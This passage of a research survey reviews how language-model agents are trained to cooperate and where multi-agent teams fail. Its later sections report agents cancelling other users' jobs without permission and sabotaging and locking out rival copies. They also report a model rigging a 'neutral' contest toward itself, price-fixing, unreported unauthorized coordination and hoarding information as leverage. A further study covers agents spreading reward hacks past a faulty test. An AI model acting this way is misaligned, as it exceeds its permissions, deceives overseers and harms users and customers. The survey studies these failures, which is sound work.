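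*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent by rewarding individual remarks in conversations such as negotiations, where each agent has a private goal. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates how much each remark contributed, and this rating is multiplied by the agent's final score. The researchers add ratings for other qualities, such as maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge, and train a second model to predict the combined reward from the conversation up to that point. This reward model then scores the agent's remarks during training. Scoring them well requires anticipating how a partner will react, so some of the knowledge about partners may be in the reward model and never reach the agent. A language model judged the trained agent, giving it 7.17 for achieving its goals in difficult scenarios and 8.31 on the full set, the best results on that benchmark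 at the time.

In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents bid for the right to make each decision, so it is at least clear which agent's decision earned a reward.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to work with people by simulating what would happen next. For each possible reply *m*, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user for a few more turns. The reward for *m* is

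the average of R*(conversation so far + *m* + simulated continuation),

where R* combines success at the user's task, a penalty for length and a rating of how engaging the conversation was. In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model writes it at once and also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks what the user needs. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply preferred the finished program, but the simulated continuations favored the question.

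### What the teams learned

The clearest evidence that shared reward changes how language models work together comes from an s³ task. Each of four agents got a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete list in order. Teams succeeded 93% of the time with shared reward, compared with 35% when the model learned by imitating successful teams and 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own list.

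With individual rewards, an agent that sent its number helped only the others. More and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers first, and many never sent their own. With a shared reward, in about 80% of teams, each agent ended up sending its number to everyone exactly once.

This is excellent teamwork, but it hardly requires a model of one's partners. At the start, nobody else knows an agent's number, so the agent should send it whoever its teammates are, just as one cook in the kitchen example should always chop. The agents do have to keep track of who has reported, but otherwise they learned to follow a protocol.

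The protocol also worked with eight agents, where teams trained with shared reward succeeded more than 20 times as often as those trained by imitation, but with sixteen agents both kinds of team struggled. If each number independently reaches a given agent with probability *q*, that agent gets all the others' numbers with probability *q*^(N − 1) in a team of N. With *q* = 0.95, that is 86% for four agents and 46% for sixteen.

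In the second s³ task, agents searched separate copies of a maze for the exit, and the team succeeded as soon as one agent found it. Here they learned to divide the search. Teams trained without messages succeeded 19 percentage points less often. Six agents trained as a team did about 7 points better than six that had trained alone and searched independently. However, the agents had started by imitating scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and reported dead ends. Without these demonstrations, teams of four had no significant advantage over four independent agents. So the designers supplied the basic way of dividing the work, and reinforcement learning improved on it.

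In the debates between models, Park and colleagues trained Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, on either math problems or logic questions about whether one statement follows from another, then tested it on the other kind. These are the percentages of correct answers by groups of three copies:

| Test | Model | First answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Original | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
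| Math | Trained on logic | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
| Logic | Original | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Logic | Trained on math | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

The original model gained nothing from a longer discussion, while the trained models kept improving. With no discussion to read, both kinds of model did about equally well. Training had therefore improved how the models used the discussion, not how well they solved problems alone. But a model that gets better at checking arguments will benefit from a discussion even if it has learned nothing about who wrote them.

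On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with its subagents. On another search test, it reached the same quality 3 to 4.5 times faster with them. These gains are harder to interpret because they come from comparing a team with a single agent, which doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of having more agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model tested, but gained no more speed from running them in parallel than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

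Jha and colleagues describe a similar problem with Avalon-M1, a system in which a trained "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. A single agent that thought for longer, using as many tokens as the whole team, achieved about three-fifths of the team's gain.

### Do the gains hold with new partners?

Adding more copies of the same model tests whether a way of working together scales, but not whether it works with unfamiliar agents. The s³ experiments guarded against private conventions in one way. They gave agents random names in each episode so that the agents couldn't learn, for example, that agent 1 always leads. This resembles shuffling the colors in Hanabi. But the researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't pair agents from separate runs, and they didn't try other kinds of model.

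Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, tested language models with new partners. They were concerned about free-riding, in which one agent learns to leave the work to the other. Suppose that both agents get 1 point if at least one of them works, and that an agent loses 0.4 points by working. A pair can settle into a pattern where one works and gets 0.6 points while the other rests and gets 1. Each has an accurate model of its partner and no reason to change. But if two resting agents from different pairs are put together, neither works and both get 0.

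The researchers trained agents in a version of Overcooked that penalized them for moving. In all 30 training runs with the standard method, one agent learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work.

Their remedy is to make agents cautious about what partners will do. During training, an imaginary partner tries to lower the agent's score but pays a penalty for departing from the real partner's behavior. The agent values an action at

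the minimum over *p* of { expected score if the partner follows *p* + KL(*p*, *x*)/τ },

where *x* is the partner's actual behavior, KL measures how far *p* departs from it, and a higher τ makes the agent more cautious. Suppose the partner works 90% of the time. Resting is worth 0.9 points on average and working is worth 0.6, so an ordinary agent rests. With τ = 10, the value of resting falls to about 0.23, and the agent works. The agent can have the same estimate of its partner in both cases, but when it's cautious, it depends less on that estimate.

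Qu and colleagues trained Qwen models of four sizes to debate math problems, then paired models that had not trained together. A pair succeeded only if both models gave the correct answer. Cautious training beat standard training in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. It also raised the Qwen model's own accuracy by 1.7 to 8.5 points when the partner was Llama 3.2-1B, an untrained model from another family.

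This is good evidence that the choice of training method affects how well models work with strangers, but it isn't evidence that team training is better than none, because the comparison was with another form of team training. Cautious models were also harder to mislead, which helps with a weak partner even if the model has learned nothing about that partner.

CollabLLM had a more demanding test, because it trained with a simulated user and was then tested with people. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama 3.1-8B, the same model with a prompt to ask questions, or the trained model. People who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those with the original model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, so training seems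 to have taught the model something that the prompt didn't.

With simulated users, training improved task performance by an average of 18.5% relative to the better of the two untrained versions. The absolute gains were smaller: on math problems, for example, the trained model succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the prompted model.

### Did the models learn more about their partners?

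The main experiments on s³, MAPoRL, CollabLLM and Qu and colleagues' cautious agents measured task success, messages, changes of answer or people's ratings. None compared how well a model predicted its partner's actions, knowledge or goals before and after training. The experiments show that training can improve teamwork, but not that it does so by improving models' understanding of their partners.

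CollabLLM comes closest to such a comparison. After training the model to help with programming, the researchers tested it on questions about short texts, some of which were ambiguous. An assistant that recognizes when it doesn't know what someone means should ask about the ambiguous questions and answer the clear ones.

The original model asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions and 10% of the clear ones. After training, those rates rose to 53% and 28%, so it also asked more often when it didn't need to. But the gap between the two rates widened, which suggests that it got better at recognizing when the other person's meaning was unclear. This is a limited understanding of a partner, and the model could have learned it from features of the questions without representing what any particular user wanted.

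The s³ agents still had trouble keeping track of one another. They sometimes repeated a search that a teammate had done, or trusted a report that nobody had checked. As a next step, Jha and colleagues suggest training agents to track what their partners know, which implies that shared reward had not taught them to do this well.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could have a model play a game like Ackerman's, in which an agent must decide whether to tell a teammate something, before and after team training. Each time, they could ask the model what its teammate knows and separately record whether it shares the information. The teammates should include models from other training runs and other companies, not just copies. A control model should get the same amount of training on the same problems, but without teammates. If the team-trained model improved more than the control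 at predicting what unfamiliar teammates know, that would support the argument that teamwork teaches models about others. If it got better at helping them but not at predicting what they know, it would probably have learned a useful habit.

### What copies and simulated users leave out

Language models have an advantage over the agents that developed private codes in Hanabi, because they communicate in a language that new partners already know, with messages like "my number is 42." But trained teams can still develop expectations about who speaks and when. An s³ agent learns to send its number once and wait until it has heard from everyone. If a teammate answers only when asked, an agent that has only worked with copies of itself might keep waiting. Training teams of different models together could help. Park and colleagues tried this with Phi-3 and two other models, and the pairs' results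 improved, but those partners had also trained together.

Simulated users may teach a model about a simplified kind of person. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with a problem to pursue and instructions to match the style of the user's earlier messages and show typical user behavior. It can answer a tenth question as patiently as the first, but real people may still be vague about what they want after several questions, or give up. The length penalty discourages long conversations, but it treats every token the same, and a person may find one repeated question more annoying than a long, useful answer. One participant in the trial complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given.

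The results with real people show that the simulation was good enough to be useful for writing documents. But participants had to continue for at least eight turns and earned $10 per conversation, so the trial couldn't measure how often ordinary users would have lost patience and left.

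## How reliably do capable AI agents work together?

One way to judge a team of AI agents is to give all of its work to a single copy of the same model and compare the results. If the single agent does better, the team lost more through poor coordination than it gained from having more members. In 2026 experiments on realistic work, teams did better in some cases and single agents in others, depending largely on how much the team's agents relied on each other. In some of the failures, agents misjudged their teammates. In others, no agent read a message in time, no agent had the authority to decide, or several agents did the same work.

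### Wrong beliefs about a partner

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, the agents had to add one feature each to the same program. The features were compatible but usually involved overlapping code. The agents worked on separate copies and couldn't see each other's changes, though they could send messages at any time. The researchers then merged both agents' changes and tested both features. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features.

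The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one failed run, they divided up the lines successfully but never discussed what values their code should use.

The researchers read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

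- **Expectation (42%):** an agent acted as if its partner were not doing something that the partner had clearly announced.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent did not do what it had promised.
- **Communication (26%):** the agents failed to exchange information or answer questions.

In an example of the first kind, one agent said it would call a function that its partner was adding, and the partner said where its code would go. The first agent then wrote its part as if the partner's code would not be there. The researchers inferred from the agent's messages and code that it had a wrong belief about its partner. But the agent might have answered correctly if asked what its partner was doing, which would mean it had an accurate model of its partner and didn't use it.

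Correcting all such expectations would help less than one might expect from the 42% figure, because a single agent also failed about half of the tasks. So coordination can account for only about 25 percentage points of the pairs' 75% failure rate. If wrong expectations caused 42% of those 25 points, correcting them would lower the failure rate by about 10 points. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 50 runs.

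Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with strangers but makes it hard to work with a partner whose code they can't see. But believing everything a partner says wouldn't solve the problem. In one run, an agent promised to add a check to the code and later said it had, and its partner relied on this, but the check was missing. If agents had to paste the code they had written into their messages, each could inspect the code without judging their partner's reliability.

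Better organization can also help without a change of model. *Relic* (2026) compares three ways of using Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of features from CooperBench. One agent completed 26 pairs, two ordinary peers completed 13, and two agents in the Relic system, which has no permanent leader, completed 28. The lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but the lead over the ordinary peers is unlikely to be. Since the model was the same, the improvement over ordinary peers came from how the system organized the agents, though the system may have helped partly by giving each agent better information about the other.

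### Tools and peers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting back a result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

An agent that uses another agent as a tool needs only a simple model of that agent. It has to know what jobs the other agent can do, but it doesn't have to predict when the other agent will start or whose instructions that agent will follow.

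Teams with a lead agent and subagents come close to this arrangement. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, both alone and as the leader of up to five subagents at a time, at two levels of reasoning effort. None of the four teams did significantly worse than the same model working alone, but only one did significantly better, by 7.3 percentage points. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much. Opus usually began by writing a "contract" for how the parts of the application would fit together, so its subagents had less need to guess what the others would build.

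Peers can also do well when they don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents organized the search themselves, and some specialized in particular types of flaw. Groups of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents that were each assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

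By those figures, the group was about three times as efficient overall, but about half of its finds were outside the directories where the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods were about equally efficient. They had only 12 finds in common. The agents on the forum were evidently good at choosing where to look, but this task provides little evidence about partner models, because one agent's mistake didn't spoil another's work.

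Communication can bring larger gains when one agent's discovery helps the rest. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without assigned roles on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems. Three agents that communicated through a shared directory did as well as 13 independent agents, and five did as well as 33. Independent agents could do better when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure. An agent can use a teammate's discovery without knowing much about the teammate, especially if it can test the discovery itself.

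Agents have more trouble when their work overlaps and keeps changing. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Agents proposed changes that then had to be merged into the shared code. In groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by avoiding each other's files.

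Staying in one's own files prevents collisions, much as a traffic rule does, but agents that do so can't improve each other's work. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their changes and worked on shared files. (The games were bad whichever model built them.)

### Messages unread and facts unused

Agents increasingly interact with other people's agents, as when several assistants fill one group order. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this in four simulated environments where users shared a limited resource. They compared teams of agents, one per user, against a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone. The users' requests competed, so these were not common-payoff games, but good compromises were available.

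They tested up to five models in each environment. Teams that could exchange messages generally did worse than the coordinator. These are the averages for Claude Opus 5:

| Shared resource | Measure | Team | Coordinator | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of best possible value | 30% | 64% | A leader that ranks jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code | Share of best possible value | 81% | 92% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
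| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions |
| Group order or booking | One user's special request honored | About half the coordinator's rate | | Making agents read their messages before ordering |

The researchers are releasing 74 scenarios from three of the environments, all but the merge queue, as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

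In the group orders, one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. That user's agent nearly always passed the request to the agent that placed the order. But the software delivered messages between an agent's turns, so the ordering agent often placed the order before the message reached it. Depending on the model, the ordering agent had seen the request in only 47% to 67% of completed orders. It honored the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had seen it, and 19% to 36% of the time when it had not.

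An agent that hasn't seen the request has an incomplete model of what its teammate wants, but even with better reasoning it could hardly infer that a stranger wants only a side dish. The researchers reran failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honored the request in 73.1% of cases, compared with 45.5% when the orders were rerun without the block. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, presumably because a leader can also order too early.

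The clinic shows a different problem. Patients' agents had to fit urgent cases into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. In half of the scenarios, facts about a patient's condition arrived over several calls. In these scenarios, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts for 57% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book. Opus agents often booked a later day instead of moving someone else's appointment. Lack of information mattered more for Sonnet 5 teams. For most of the patients they missed, no single agent ever had all the facts.

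The researchers then told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, to use information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, higher than the coordinators' rates. But the coordinators had not received these instructions and might have improved with them too. For Opus 5, the same-day rule probably accounted for most of the improvement, since other sets of instructions that included it worked about as well. That rule is about scheduling patients and has little to do with understanding teammates.

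Teams can also fail to use private information even after plenty of discussion. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions such as whom to hire. The facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option, but some agents also had private facts that favored the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time, while groups of other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

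An agent that knows which facts its teammates lack has a reason to share them, but the teammates must also give those facts enough weight. An accurate model of what teammates know helps mainly with sharing. A rule that all agents must list their facts before any of them gives an opinion might help with both, and agents could follow it without modeling each other.

An older and broader study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), gives a different impression of how common these failures are. It sorted failures in seven popular systems into 14 types. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists how common each type was, presenting the numbers as results for its own agents, although they match figures in Cemri and colleagues' paper. Problems between agents made up 32.3% of failures, but ignoring another agent's input made up only 1.9%, and withholding information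 0.8%. The most common problem in this category, at 13.2%, was an agent acting against its own reasoning.

Wrong beliefs about teammates may have been common despite these numbers, because the categories describe what agents visibly did. An agent that repeats a step or doesn't ask a question may have misjudged what its teammate knew. The study also used models such as GPT-4o, often in systems with set roles, which give agents fewer chances to misunderstand who is doing what.

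### Nobody in charge

In Paliskara and colleagues' first environment, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent to run their jobs overnight. The agents shared a budget too small for all the jobs, so someone had to decide which to drop. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents did something at some point. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did.

The GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, on average 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the agents that interfered may have judged the priorities fairly well. But their users' colleagues would have been unhappy to find their jobs cancelled. An agent could work out from a perfect model of its partners which job matters least to the group, but not whether it's entitled to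 cancel that job.

Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results for Claude teams of every size. When the researchers told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator. The leader needed to know about everyone's jobs, but the other agents no longer had to predict what their teammates would do. Even a leader that could only give advice helped.

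A shared rule can sometimes replace the leader, because each agent can use it to work out whose turn it is without knowing how its teammates think. In the merge queue, four agents each wanted to get a correction into a program before a deadline, but there wasn't time for all four. Teams achieved 97% of the best possible value when every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader used its first message to drop the correction ranked last. The researchers ran each scenario with the leader only five times, however. Without a leader, Opus 5 agents did about as well when they knew the order, but Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last correction.

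Putting an agent in charge doesn't always help. Cemri and colleagues found that giving the "CEO" agent the final say raised one system's success rate by 9.4%. But when Anthropic tried making one agent the CEO of the groups building the fantasy game, and tried assigning roles to teams, neither helped much. A CEO can settle who works on what, but someone still has to make hundreds of changes fit together. Leaders seem to help most when the team's main problem is a decision that nobody else has the authority to make.

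### Duplicated work

Agents based on the same model often have the same idea at the same time. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked another group of agents to work together and each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program.

Each of these agents could have predicted the others well by asking what it would do itself. But many of them might then have switched to the same second choice, like the two agents who keep colliding at the doors. They need a way to make different choices, such as a numbered list, random choice or a rule that the first agent to claim a name keeps it.

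The same similarity can overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a computer system with limited capacity and no other way to coordinate. Many started programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. An agent that foresees this may still keep sending requests, because it would lose its place if it stopped alone. The agents need a queue, or at least somewhere to agree on one. Anthropic suggests a central forum, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and their willingness to collaborate.

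Coding agents can successfully divide work by agreement even when they can't see each other's changes. In the successful runs that Khatua and colleagues examined, agents named the exact lines each would edit, or both confirmed who would do what. Confirmation matters because an agent that announces a plan doesn't know whether its partner noticed. But agreements get harder to maintain as teams grow. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

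### How much would better information help?

*AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) partially tests how much better information about teammates would help. Teams of 3 to 20 agents attempted tasks in an online role-playing game. In one task, miners had to supply a smelter, who supplied smiths, who made weapons. The agents had different skills and could learn about each other's progress only through chat.

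The researchers tested smaller, cheaper models rather than the strongest available. Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 52% of the main tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45% of them, while GPT-5 Mini managed 36% and DeepSeek R1-70B only 20%. The researchers also classified about 61 communication errors by Gemini agents. The largest group, with 23 errors, was outdated or redundant messages. For example, one agent asked a wizard whether it had the sticks for its staff after the wizard had already made the staff. Shu and colleagues think such errors probably come from misjudging other agents' situations.

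When one agent could see all the messages and coordinate the team, the success rate rose to 60.0%. The other 40% of attempts failed despite this well-informed coordinator, although it could see every message without knowing what every agent was doing or would do next. Shu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difficulty to planning and allocating resources over many steps.

They also report that teams without communication completed 17.6% of tasks when given a plan written by people and 22.9% without one, and suggest that agents following a fixed plan got stuck when a teammate fell behind. That is plausible, but the percentages look like 6 of 34 and 8 of 35 tasks, which would be too few to tell whether the plan did any harm. If the version with the coordinator was tested on the same small set, where ordinary teams completed 54.3% of tasks, its advantage is also only about two tasks.

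*CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams of simulated robots, similarly found that letting agents communicate generally improved coordination but only partly made up for the lack of a central view of every robot's situation.

### Do newer models do better?

Newer models do better on several of these tests. In *CoCoBench*, the average success rate fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady while weaker models declined more. Chirra and colleagues found that only the most capable models wrote programs that coordinated very well with programs from separate runs.

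Anthropic also measured something close to how accurately an agent models its partners. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on overlapping reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62%. The stronger model was evidently better at working out which scouts to trust, or at least at discounting reports that didn't fit with the others.

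But more capable models haven't made teams reliable. The models in Paliskara and colleagues' study were newer than those in *CooperBench*, and each could handle the individual requests, yet their teams left most of the available value unclaimed in the computing-budget task. When Anthropic gave agents conflicting instructions, it also found that model strength didn't guarantee cooperation. Opus 5 never interfered with a colleague's jobs without permission, but its teams still needed someone to decide which jobs to run.

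## Does understanding others make an agent help them?

An agent can know exactly what a teammate needs and still not provide it. Most of the coordination failures described so far happened among agents pursuing a shared goal, so they don't show how an agent behaves when it gains nothing by helping, or when the agents around it work for different people.

### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) introduces a game in which agents don't have to guess what their teammates need and lose nothing by providing it. Ten copies of a language model play employees of one company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with some that nobody else has. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request and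 send as many pieces as they like, and they keep a copy of whatever they send.

An agent earns $10,000 for every task it submits and nothing for sending information. If R₁ is what the first agent earns, R₂ what the second earns, and so on, the instructions tell every agent to maximize the company's total revenue,

W = R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀.

Sending a piece of information doesn't change the sender's earnings, but it helps raise W. A selfish agent would therefore be indifferent to sending it, while an agent that followed its instructions would always send it. An agent can request everything it needs in one round and submit its tasks in the next, so a perfect team completes about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. A simple program that played this way averaged 204 tasks.

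A team can fall short because its agents don't send what others request, or because they are bad at requesting information and submitting tasks. To separate these causes, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece from every agent that held it. In another, software answered every request. They also tried three changes to the ordinary game. One was a set of explicit rules: request all you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. Another was a $1,000 bonus for each piece an agent shared. The third hid the other agents' earnings and public notices, along with the agent's own earlier thoughts. Its effects were mixed: it more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's very low output but cut Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. This table gives the tasks completed in the other versions, as percentages of the program's 204:

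| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Sending automated | Explicit rules | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
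| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Teams of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents did badly when they had to request information themselves. They did well when software made the requests, so they evidently sent information when asked. Teams of o3 agents had the opposite problem. They were very poor at sending information, but excellent at getting it when software did the sending.

The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting. About 39% of o3's thoughts contained language about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect from an agent that treats information as something to sell.

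Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling to cooperate, but the evidence for this is much weaker. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage. Its teams did far worse when software made their requests for them, which is odd if the software only made the requests more complete. In that version, o3-mini agents answered fewer requests, but they also failed to submit about 40% of the tasks for which they already had all the information, which isn't withholding. The software sent requests to every holder in every round, and the agents may have had trouble keeping up.

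The explicit rules helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 most, but the rules covered requesting, sending and submitting, so the gains don't show which of these had been the problem. There was almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its score (0.16), though with only eight models, all from 2025, a fairly strong relationship in either direction remains possible. The study does show that a highly competent model can have exact information about what a teammate needs and still not send it.

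### Reasons for helping

An agent that helps others may stop when circumstances change. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to distinguish agents that value another agent's success for its own sake from agents that help because they expect to benefit. In their simulated environment, an agent pays 10 credits per round to keep running, and the platform shuts it down if its balance falls below zero. In one round, for example, an agent with 9 credits can choose either a job that pays it 1 credit, just enough to survive, or a package that pays it nothing and pays another agent 100.

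The researchers varied what they told the agent about the other agent, and whether future partners would learn of its choices. Claude Fable 5.1 valued credits for nearly any other agent as highly as its own, and whether future partners would learn of its choices made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol gave more when they would, which suggests that it was partly protecting its reputation.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also often willing to be shut down so that an agent described as its "continuation" could earn more. It almost never did this for an agent described as its "fork", although the descriptions were otherwise identical. The model became much less generous when told that researchers would repeat the test many times and score it by its average credits. Perrault and Wilder doubt that results from any one setting predict behavior in others, because current models' dispositions change so easily with the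 framing. So a developer who sees agents help each other in a test can't assume that they will do so in deployment.

### Three agents, one codebase

Anthropic studied agents whose instructions conflicted. Three copies of one Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Each copy worked on its own machine, while the program ran on a fourth, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

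With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They stopped each other's programs and disguised their own. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. Most runs with the earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or never reached a settlement.

The conflict arose because the agents had a wrong model of the others, which were only following their own instructions. Anthropic thinks the two earlier AI models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do. In many of the runs that ended well, agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologized, removed their harmful programs and asked a human to intervene. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

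A more accurate model of the other agents seems to have helped a great deal, but it didn't always prevent fighting. In some runs, Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute by testing which version of the program performed best. In one run, the agent using the Rust language expected to win. It looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favor Rust, and reminded itself not to appear to be choosing a measure that suited it. To do this, it had to predict what its rivals would accept, so the understanding that helped it make peace also gave it an advantage. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

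Only one set of instructions could be carried out, so at least two users were bound to be disappointed. But the users had not agreed to the contest or its scoring, and someone responsible for the program might have chosen a different language for reasons other than speed. The agents that held a contest made a decision that other agents left to people by asking a human to intervene.

Agents can also cooperate at the expense of people outside the group. Anthropic had between three and eight agents sell the same goods, each with instructions to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Their predictions of each other were good enough to keep prices high, so customers would have paid more.

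Agents may not tell people about such cooperation. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in unauthorized coordination and that none alerted the company.

### Bad habits

Agents that respond to what their teammates do can also learn to cheat from them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. In teams, each agent could read a record of the code its teammates had submitted. An automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one.

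Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other OpenAI models were also more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but not every model was. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat.

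Rejecting a cheat did not stop others from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Cheating also carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, whose record was empty. On that problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

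Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed each agent the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the next round to 30% three rounds later, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task.

It isn't clear how much the cheating depended on having teammates. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Of 68 agents working alone with no example to copy, 30 cheated after reading one sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that a teammate's cheat also shows them a method that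 works. The agent doesn't need to understand the teammate who wrote the code in either case.

Agents responded to good advice from teammates, but less so once the automatic check had approved a cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

### Would a better understanding of people make AI safer?

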